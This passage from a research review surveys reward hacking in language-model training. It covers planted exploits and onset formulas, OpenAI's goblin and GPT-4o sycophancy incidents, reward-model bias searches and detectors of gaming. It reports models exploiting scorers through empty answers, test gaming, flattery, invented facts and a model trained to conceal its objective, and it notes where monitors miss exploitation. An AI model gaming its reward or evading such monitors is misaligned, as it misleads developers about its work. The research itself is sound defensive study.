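Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. The predicted steps come from a formula, fitted to the main runs, in which the time to exploitation is roughly inversely proportional to exposure. That would follow if a pattern had to collect a roughly fixed number of rewards before exploitation began, and in the main runs the exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 by that point. In all six runs, exploitation began within the recorded 90% window but at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, so the formula consistently predicted it too late.

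These tests left out cases where the top two patterns had similar exposure. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy only if the leading pattern had at least 1.3 times the exposure of the next one and at least 2.5 expected rewards per step. They dropped another pair because sampling error made it too uncertain which pattern led.

In the other four runs, a rule rejected one pattern, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit next in three of these runs, while the false acceptance rate did not in any of them. When the rule blocked the pattern the model had exploited in the original run, the model started exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later than it had started exploiting the first.

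### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Half of the runs with the four main judges used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and half used easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Among the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems in 7 pairs and on the easy problems in none. Some patterns did not become more common on easy problems at an exposure of 9.4, although a pattern with an exposure of 1.92 had increased sharply on hard ones.

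The judges were no more gullible on hard problems. Early in training they accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns on both sets. The difference lies in how GRPO, the optimiser in these runs, rescales rewards within each group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, every accepted response gets a rescaled reward, or advantage, of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If the judge accepts only one of eight responses, that response gets an advantage of 2.5, but if it accepts seven, each gets 0.35. On hard problems, an empty answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, while on easy problems it shares the reward with several correct solutions. The exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted exploit got about 2.6 times as large an advantage on the hard set.

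Rejections matter as well. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses in its group. Lyu and colleagues express this as an expected advantage, with q₀ for the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts:

production rate × (false acceptance rate − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

In the worked example, when q₀ is 0.22, which is typical of the hard problems, the score is 0.019 for the common pattern and 0.008 for the rare one. When q₀ is 0.64, which is typical of the easy problems, the scores are −0.001 and 0.003. Training would then discourage the common pattern despite its higher exposure, because the judge accepts it on 61% of problems and an average response on 64%. This score raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly by ranking such patterns lower. It also helps explain the masked run in which exposure failed. The judge falsely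 accepted the predicted winner 30% of the time and accepted 26% of all responses, so training would barely reinforce that pattern.

The evidence for this mechanism is good but indirect. Lyu and colleagues calculated the advantages from average acceptance rates because their logs didn't include every group. The two sets of problems also came from partly different sources. The gap in advantages remains when the comparison is limited to problems from one source, but no training run was limited in that way.

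### How a second pattern takes over

Exposure describes the policy before training changes it. In six runs, a second pattern took off after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often than the first. When two patterns were planted, the one that initially lost could recover from a very low starting point. In one run, an empty explanation with an exposure of 0.89 took off 20 steps after the leading pattern and had replaced it by step 300.

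The comparison within groups can explain this too. At first the average response is accepted about a fifth of the time, so both patterns beat the average, and the one that collects rewards faster becomes more common. Once that pattern fills most groups, the average approaches the pattern's own acceptance rate. If that rate is 61%, the pattern no longer has an advantage over the rest of the group, but the explanation, with a rate of 90%, is well above average and spreads if the policy still produces it. In another run with the same two patterns, the policy had already stopped producing the explanation, and the first pattern stayed dominant.

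A developer who measures exposure once, before training, will therefore learn what the policy is likely to exploit first. The false acceptance rate is a better guide to how the policy may eventually behave.

### How far the result extends

All of this evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The main runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, and about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples for each were planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues could detect only the 14 patterns they looked for.

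The planting matters most. In the three control runs without it, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. If the onset formula held at the natural production rate, exploitation would take more than 11,000 steps to begin, even with a judge that accepted every pattern. This extrapolates far beyond the 300-step runs, but it shows why a seriously flawed judge can look safe in a short experiment.

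Policies can exploit scorers without planted patterns, as the one in Huang and colleagues' experiment did. That policy started from a base model with no instruction tuning, which may produce stray symbols more often, but its larger size and longer training run could also explain the difference.

Many of the features that reward models score highly are already common when training starts. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on learned reward models, with nothing planted. For Llama-3.1-8B, the sycophancy rate rose from 34.1% to 67.6% on a test of whether a model keeps its correct answer when the user disagrees. In a test of length bias, the average response grew from 142 to 341 tokens, while its overlap with reference summaries rose only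 from 22.8 to 24.1. In programming, the share of solutions that gamed the visible tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9%. The starting rate of 3.8% is close to the highest dose in Lyu's experiment, but it came from ordinary fine-tuning.

In the programming experiment, the model also improved at the task while it gamed its scorer. The share of problems it solved under hidden tests rose from 31.6% to 37.1% during the same training, so a developer who looked only at that number would have seen progress.

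### Features that come with good answers

An empty answer replaces a real attempt, but a policy can add flattery or a favoured word to a good answer. These additions can spread because the rest of the answer earned the reward. The keyword spread this way in Hahm and colleagues' experiments.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured when a policy begins to exploit a known bias in its judge. They created each bias by adding a fixed bonus to the judge's score whenever a response contained a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a set format. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on each bias in two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Because they knew both the bonus and the score without it, they could tell when the exploitation began.

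Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in the six runs where it occurred. To explain the spread, the researchers compared each feature's odds of appearing in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. For self-praise, the odds in successful responses were about half those in unsuccessful ones, and the policy took 460 and 478 steps to exploit it. For the particular words and the blessing, the odds were about equal, and exploitation began between steps 68 and 116. With only six runs, this pattern rests largely on the contrast between self-praise and the other features, and self-praise may differ from them in other ways.

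In the other two of the eight settings, the policy never exploited the bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the policy produced the blessing too rarely when following instructions, and the format too rarely when answering health questions. The bonus was available every time the feature appeared, so producing the feature rarely would be enough to keep exposure low.

Finding a feature and producing it reliably are separate obstacles. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the words, the blessing and the self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. The format also spread much more slowly than the others once the policy had begun to exploit it. Its share among high-scoring responses took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, so a larger reward didn't make up for the difficulty of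 writing in that format.

### Do more capable policies find more flaws?

Greater capability could make a model more or less likely to exploit flaws in its scorer. A stronger model can produce formats and arguments that a weaker one can't, so it can exploit more flaws. But it also solves more problems honestly, and the experiments with hard and easy prompts suggest that this makes each exploit less rewarding.

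Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher gold reward. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to over-optimise sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a scorer.

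*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar result across a wider range of model sizes. It trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with the same weak judge and checked the judge's verdicts against a panel of three stronger models. The panel rated the larger policies higher. But as training went on, the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited, and that share grew at a comparable rate for all three policies.

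In other studies, larger models exploit flaws less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that hacking by models that process both images and text declined with size but persisted at 32 billion parameters, where the rate was 11.9% even with the better of two reward designs. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents on tests they could see and on hidden tests of the same specification. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests. Even the strongest passed fewer of the hidden tests, and the weaker ones passed far fewer. These results fit the idea that a model is more likely to rely on a narrow trick when it can't solve the whole problem.

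*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found a similar pattern for length, which smaller models pushed further beyond their training data than larger models did. Weak policies may well be the most likely to exploit a feature that takes no skill to produce.

The order can reverse when the exploit takes skill. In a programming environment studied in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only in models above a certain size. On the study's scale, it reached 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for one with 14 billion. It emerged together with a measurable ability to reason about what the evaluator would accept. None of the simple patterns in Lyu's experiment requires that ability.

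How a model was trained may matter more than its size. The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about the effect of size from exploit rates measured on different models, because their training, prompts and tasks also differ. It cites a comparison within one model family on a tool-use benchmark, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, which is V3 trained further with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time.

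Whether a stronger policy is safer with a given scorer therefore depends partly on how hard its training prompts are. On a fixed set of prompts, it will probably gain less reward from empty answers, since fewer of the prompts are hard for it. If developers then train it on harder problems, correct solutions become rare again, and an exploit gets a large advantage.

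## Has this happened in deployed systems?

OpenAI has described two cases in which ChatGPT seems to have picked up a flaw in its scorer without anyone's help. In one, a reward for an optional personality favoured metaphors about goblins. In the other, a reward based on users' approval helped make the model flatter people. These cases matter because experiments with planted patterns and known biases don't show whether a large commercial model will pick up such a flaw on its own. However, both accounts come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't check most of the data behind them.

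### A reward for sounding nerdy

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal tics and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across a few uses of them. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which nobody found especially alarming at the time.

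The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that creature words were most common in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's several personalities. The Nerdy system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, described a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its average response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere.

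The prompt could explain part of that, so OpenAI also examined the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

This is good evidence that the words correlated with higher reward, but weaker evidence that they caused it. An output that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and a reward for playfulness should score it higher. Pairs of outputs that differed only in the creature words would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports none. It also doesn't report how much the scores differed or whether they came from a trained reward model or a prompted judge.

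Still, the fault most likely lies in the scorer. It was meant to measure a style, but it seems to have treated a single word that takes no effort to produce as evidence of it. Even a slight preference for that word could have been enough to cause the problem.

### How the goblins reached everyone else

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. To find out why, the company tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. To use invented numbers, mentions might rise from 1 in 100 responses to 1 in 10 with the prompt, and from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 without it. Responses with the Nerdy prompt could then contain most of the goblin mentions even as mentions also became more common without it.

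OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop. The policy receives rewards for a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs happen to contain a creature. Creatures then become more common in the policy's outputs. Developers reuse some of those outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate them and makes it still more likely to mention creatures. In the terms of Lyu's experiments, each pass through the loop raises the rate at which the next policy produces the pattern before any reward is given.

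OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", which supports the middle step of this account. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI doesn't report how many such examples it found or how a model trained without them behaved, so how much the reused data contributed can only be inferred.

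Growth also looks less even in live traffic than in the training samples. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives OpenAI's figures for the change in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. Equal proportional growth therefore can't fully explain what users saw. Prompts that ask for a sober style may have suppressed goblin mentions, and people who choose different personalities probably ask for different things.

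Independent researchers have since tried to reproduce the spread in small models. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that included the word "goblin", always under one system prompt, and then tested them under others. When the training prompt was the generic "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4% on average under the others, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, much as the Nerdy prompt did, the gap was 61.9 points, so the habit was mostly confined to the training prompt.

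They explain the difference by how far a prompt moves the model from its default character. Across 15 training prompts and four behaviours, larger shifts in the model's activations were associated with less spread. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

On this evidence, imitation under the Nerdy prompt alone would probably not have spread the goblin habit so far. It may have spread further because developers reused the outputs without the Nerdy prompt, which would have taught the model the habit as part of its default character, though OpenAI doesn't say which prompts accompanied the examples. Reinforcement learning may also spread habits more readily than imitation does. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with a flawed grader. The model exploited the grader in 49.8% of responses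 under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade it.

### What OpenAI did about the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's live traffic dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples containing creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before these changes, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's query. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the instruction.

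The drop in March doesn't test OpenAI's explanation, because retiring the personality removed both the prompt that encouraged playful language and the traffic where mentions of goblins were concentrated. A better test would be to train a new model without the reward and the contaminated examples, but OpenAI had no such result when it published its account. The instruction to Codex suppresses mentions of goblins without fixing the underlying cause, so they return if the instruction is removed.

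### A reward for pleasing users

In the second, more serious case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

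OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback. A longer post on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a new reward signal in the update based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

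Changes to a reward that pass testing separately can fail together. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the primary reward subtracts 1 point for a flattering answer and two new signals each add 0.6. With only one of the new signals, flattery still loses 0.4 points overall and training discourages it, but with both it gains 0.2 points and training makes it more common. A developer who tests the signals one at a time would not see this happen.

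OpenAI presents this explanation as an early assessment and hedges most of it. It says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift and that memory sometimes made the effects worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Neither post compares versions of the model trained with and without the new reward, or reports how sycophantic the model was before and after the update. The users' complaints and the rollback establish that the model had become too flattering, but the account of which factors caused this, and how much each contributed, rests on OpenAI's judgement.

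### Approval as a training signal

Meta ran a cleaner test of the same kind of reward, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The test used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a response. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy that differed only in the weight on this reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on the helpfulness and safety rewards stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

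In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, Love reactions rose by 9.7% at the middle weight and 28% at the highest. The tone became more positive and bubbly. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell in both versions, with a larger drop at the higher weight. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both. When the researchers optimized too strongly for this reward, the policy learned to end with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

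The goodbyes make sense given the data, because users often gave a heart when they ended a conversation warmly. The reward model had looked reliable beforehand, since its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests across ten earlier chatbots that nobody had optimised for hearts. That correlation is weak evidence that the score is reliable for a policy trained to raise it, because such a policy can write a warm goodbye even when the conversation hasn't gone well.

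OpenAI's fault probably lay in its choice of feedback and how much influence it gave that feedback, rather than in errors predicting it. OpenAI doesn't say how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into rewards, but it almost certainly used a learned scorer to predict them, because a training run produces responses that no user has rated. Even a perfect predictor of thumbs-up would reward flattery if users like flattery. The feedback was a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted, since its published guidelines for model behaviour included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and it had too much influence in the combined rewards. Tests of ordinary reward models show that paid annotators share some of this taste for agreement, so replacing users with annotators would not have removed the problem entirely.

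### The checks that passed and the warning that didn't count

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with those of other users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded positively. The company later called this the wrong decision.

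The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use, which reflect the same approval that the new reward had encouraged. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments in which people exposed to a sycophantic model were more likely to say they would use it again. A rise in returning users is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't become more sycophantic.

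*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, provides an outside check on this account. It reports that the version released in April was called HH inside the company. Users in the A/B tests preferred HH and were more likely to return daily, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

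The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had identified the specific problem before the release. The newspaper's account of the cause is closer to OpenAI's first post, since the teams that examined HH concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

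### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to give more weight to testers' hands-on observations. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users. OpenAI later trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as part of the reward in training.

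On OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early live tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them itself and compared GPT-5 with a later GPT-4o, not with the update it had withdrawn. The card also doesn't say whether OpenAI used the same scorer for training and testing. If it did, some of the offline gain could come from the model adapting to that scorer.

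User approval still mattered to the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold, and that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people. He linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. User reactions can also help find faults, and *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes using them to find behaviour that nobody thought to test before release.

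### Which failures become public

Two cases can't show how often deployed models exploit their scorers, and these two are probably not typical. A word search finds every mention of goblins, and a company loses little by admitting the problem. If a reward made answers slightly less accurate or slightly overconfident, there would be no keyword to search for. Users might even prefer those answers, and a developer who noticed the problem would have more reason to keep quiet.

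The flattery in the GPT-4o update became public because users noticed it within days, but milder flattery had attracted less attention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI chose it anyway because an older version would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. After the April release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault.

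## How can reliance on cheap features be detected?

OpenAI found the goblins by searching for words that its staff already suspected. Developers can test a scorer in a similar way, by changing only a suspected feature and measuring how the score changes. Features that nobody suspects are harder to find, and recent methods use language models to search for them. Other detectors examine the policy's outputs during training, because some features become common only then.

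### Changing one feature at a time

Averaging the difference in score over many counterfactual pairs gives a direct estimate of how much a feature is worth:

effect = average of [score(with feature) − score(without feature)]

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) calculated such effects for Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B. On a broad mix of 512 prompts, bold text raised the score by 0.39 points and lists by only 0.02. On 64 requests for how-to guides, lists raised it by 2.30 points, so an average over many topics can hide a strong preference within one of them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.39 points corresponds to winning 60% of comparisons, and 2.30 points to 91%.

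Comparing existing responses that have the feature with those that don't is easier than rewriting responses, but it can make a scorer seem to reward a feature it ignores. Suppose a scorer gives 5 points to correct answers and none to wrong ones, regardless of length. If 80% of the long answers in the test data are correct and 40% of the short ones are, the long answers will average 4 points and the short ones 2.

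This happens with real reward models. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found much larger effects for length with simple comparisons than with its causal estimates, and suggests that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That fits Fein and colleagues' finding that most of the correlation between reward and length came from differences between prompts.

Rewriting can mislead because a language model told to change one feature usually changes others too. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

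Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting the text a second time. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it started with a vowel again, and the new version still scored −5.6. Neither rewrite contains typos, so the difference between them is zero, which is correct. In general, the method removes the feature from a text that has it and then restores it, or adds it to a text that lacks it and then removes it. It compares the two rewrites and never uses the original's score. As the researchers added more typos, this estimate stayed near zero, while the simple comparison and the single rewrite became less accurate. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 reviews cost only about $60.

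The correction assumes that the unintended changes are the same, on average, in both directions, and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on whether the feature is present. The first assumption can easily fail for length. A model may add examples or mistakes when it lengthens an answer, whereas shortening one doesn't require new content. A second rewrite won't cancel those additions, so part of the measured effect of length may come from the new content.

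Adding a feature can also have a different effect from removing it, and Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately. To learn what a policy could gain by gaming the scorer, a developer needs to estimate the effect of adding the feature to texts that lack it.

### Searching for features nobody has listed

A pair test is useful only once someone has thought of a feature to test. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated that step. They call a feature a bias if it raises the reward on average while a strong judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tends to prefer the version without it. Their search works as follows:

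1. A language model writes prompts on a narrow topic, several open models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads the answers with their scores and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention biases, so that it won't simply list the well-known ones.
3. A rewriting model produces versions of the answers with and without each feature, and the researchers measure the effect on the reward and on the judge's choices.
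4. The search keeps the features that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge, and a language model proposes variations on them. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.
5. The researchers test the surviving features on new prompts with three rewriting models from different companies. They discard duplicates and anything people wouldn't object to, and test the rest once more on unseen prompts.

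Running this on 20 topics produced 17 candidates, all from 7 of the topics. In the final test, 10 of the candidates had statistically significant effects on both the reward and the judge's choices.

The most surprising of the ten was found after a typo in one sampled answer about politics led the language model to propose spelling errors as a feature. Spelling errors lowered the reward by 0.40 points, and a variation, doubled words, lowered it by 0.76. But the next variation, extra spaces between words, raised it by 0.91. A search that stopped after the first round of proposals would have missed this bias. Triple spaces raised the reward by 0.41, and the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. The same bias appeared in many other conversational topics, though not all.

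When users asked about events that never happened, the reward model also gave higher rewards to answers containing an uncited quotation from a named official. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy suspected a broader preference for invented facts, so they tested answers with specific, plausible but false details about the event. These details raised the reward by 2.52 points, although the judge preferred answers with them only 15.6% of the time.

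The method relies heavily on the judge's idea of a good answer. One of the ten biases is a suggestion that a user distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, which many readers would consider sensible. The method can also make the more worrying mistake of missing a real bias. If the judge and the reward model both overvalue a feature, it doesn't count as a bias and the search discards it. Sycophancy is a plausible example, because in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three judges, including an earlier Claude model, chose flattering answers much more often than people did.

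Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also tested what else the search might miss by planting preferences for three features in a reward model and checking whether the language model would propose them. The language model often did, even when random noise was much larger than the planted preference. It did best when the feature was neither rare nor nearly universal in the sampled answers. If no sampled answer contains a feature, the search can find it only through a lucky variation, as it did with the triple spaces. These success rates are rough because each condition had only ten trials.

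### What counts as confirmation

Two other search methods need different materials and use different tests to confirm a bias. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that explain their verdicts. It requires pairs of responses in which the better one is known, a starting list of seven biases, and a stronger "teacher" model. The teacher rewrites the worse response in each pair to show one of the known biases. If the judge then picks the wrong response, it has to explain its choice, then justify that explanation in more depth. The teacher reads these justifications and names any new bias it finds.

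To confirm a new bias, the teacher adds it to the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objectively correct labels. The bias goes on the list if the judge's error rate rises at all. This procedure found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven judges, and the average error rate was 6.9 percentage points higher with these biases than without them.

This is a lenient test, because a rewrite with no real effect would pass about half the time by chance. The 6.9-point figure is also inflated, because Lai and colleagues measured it on the same data they used to select the biases. They also rewrite each wrong answer only once, so more polished writing could mislead the judge regardless of which bias the teacher meant to add.

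Lai and colleagues checked two alternative explanations: that the rewriting corrected wrong answers, and that it made answers longer. It rarely corrected wrong answers, since the share of pairs with matching answers rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%. To test length, they cut the rewritten answers back to their original length on another benchmark, RewardBench. The full-length rewrites had raised two judges' error rates by about 21 points on average, and the shortened ones raised them by 2.2. Lai and colleagues conclude that length isn't the main cause. But most of the effect disappeared with the extra text, and cutting may also have removed the biased passages, so the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of those passages.

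Reward models give a score without an explanation, so *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a separate language model to explain why one response scored higher than another, starting from explanations written by GPT-4o. The method doesn't need a list of biases or labels for the correct answer. Each explanation names a behaviour, such as a particular way of opening an answer. To test it, a rewriting model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the lower-scoring response's score rises and the other's falls. He and colleagues then train the explainer to prefer explanations that pass.

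Testing both directions partly guards against the rewriting problem. A rewriting model that improved every text would raise both scores, and the explanation would fail the test. For one reward model, the share of explanations that passed in both directions rose from 32% to 48% after the extra training, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. Passing shows only that a behaviour affects the score. Accuracy would pass the same test as padding, so He and colleagues still have to decide which behaviours have nothing to do with quality.

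### Catching exploitation during training

All of these methods test text produced before the policy adapts to the scorer, so developers also need to monitor the policy's outputs during training. Such monitors are hard to evaluate because nobody knows exactly when exploitation began in an ordinary training run.

Wang, Hao and colleagues use their planted biases to set a reference point for when exploitation starts. They choose the first step at which both the gap between the scores with and without the bonus exceeds a threshold and enough of the high-scoring responses contain the favoured feature. They repeat this with 12 combinations of thresholds and use the most common result.

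They then gave detectors the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from each run, but not the bonus. The first detector, an AI agent built for the task, compares responses from early and late in training, proposes a feature that may have spread, counts it with code and narrows down the step at which it began to increase sharply. The second is Claude Code, a general coding agent. The third, a simpler monitor, examines each step separately. The table shows the step at which each detector estimated that exploitation began in the six runs where it occurred.

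| Task and planted bias | Reference | Purpose-built agent | Claude Code (Opus) | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Health, particular words | 91 | 86 | 110 | missed |
| Health, blessing | 68 | 75 | 90 | missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 450 | missed |

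The purpose-built agent was off by an average of 20 steps, and most of that error came from the format run, where the feature spread slowly. The step-by-step monitor missed three of the six runs, and a version that also had access to the scores missed the same three. A single blessing at the end of an answer looks harmless, so a detector has to compare early responses with later ones to find that nearly all of the later ones contain one.

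That comparison needs responses from after exploitation began, so these results measure how well the agent can date the problem in retrospect. An alarm during training would come later. All six runs contained exploitation, so the results can't show how often the agent raises false alarms. Each run had only one planted bias, whereas a real scorer has many. Any bias in the underlying judge affects both the "clean" score and the total, so it never widens the gap between them.

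Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model trained to exploit known biases of reward models and conceal that it does so. Auditors can use it to test whether their techniques uncover the hidden objective in a finished model when they have no training logs to compare.

### How well detectors recognise gaming in a transcript

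In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets of reward hacking, a broad term that includes padding an answer, agreeing with a user and tampering with a test. They gave six off-the-shelf language models 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets and asked for the probability that each transcript showed hacking. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUC of 0.962 and classified 93% of the transcripts correctly. GPT-5 Nano had an AUC of 0.817 and flagged 35% of the honest transcripts.

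The four strongest models that Quan and colleagues could test on every dataset were right 91% to 95% of the time on "output style gaming", the category closest to cheap features. This probably overstates how well they would do against a real reward model, because many of the examples come from a dataset whose prompts openly state the flawed measure. For instance, a prompt may state that a recommendation letter will be scored partly on its number of positive words, so a detector can learn from the prompt what to look for. The category also covers only padding, and sycophancy appears only in a separate set of multiple-choice questions.

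The detectors did worse on MALT and TRACE, two datasets of long transcripts in which a model uses tools over many turns. (This TRACE is unrelated to the safety-classifier test of the same name.) The same four models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate there than on the other datasets, and the share of hacking they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that these datasets also differ in length, task and labelling method, so tool use may not be the cause.

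Training a detector helped on average, but not on every dataset. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this with each dataset held out in turn. The average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on the dataset with openly stated measures it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. A detector trained on free-form answers reached 0.997 on new examples of the same kind but 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, worse than guessing. Detectors of gaming can evidently learn shortcuts too, like the prompt classifiers that recognised their datasets.

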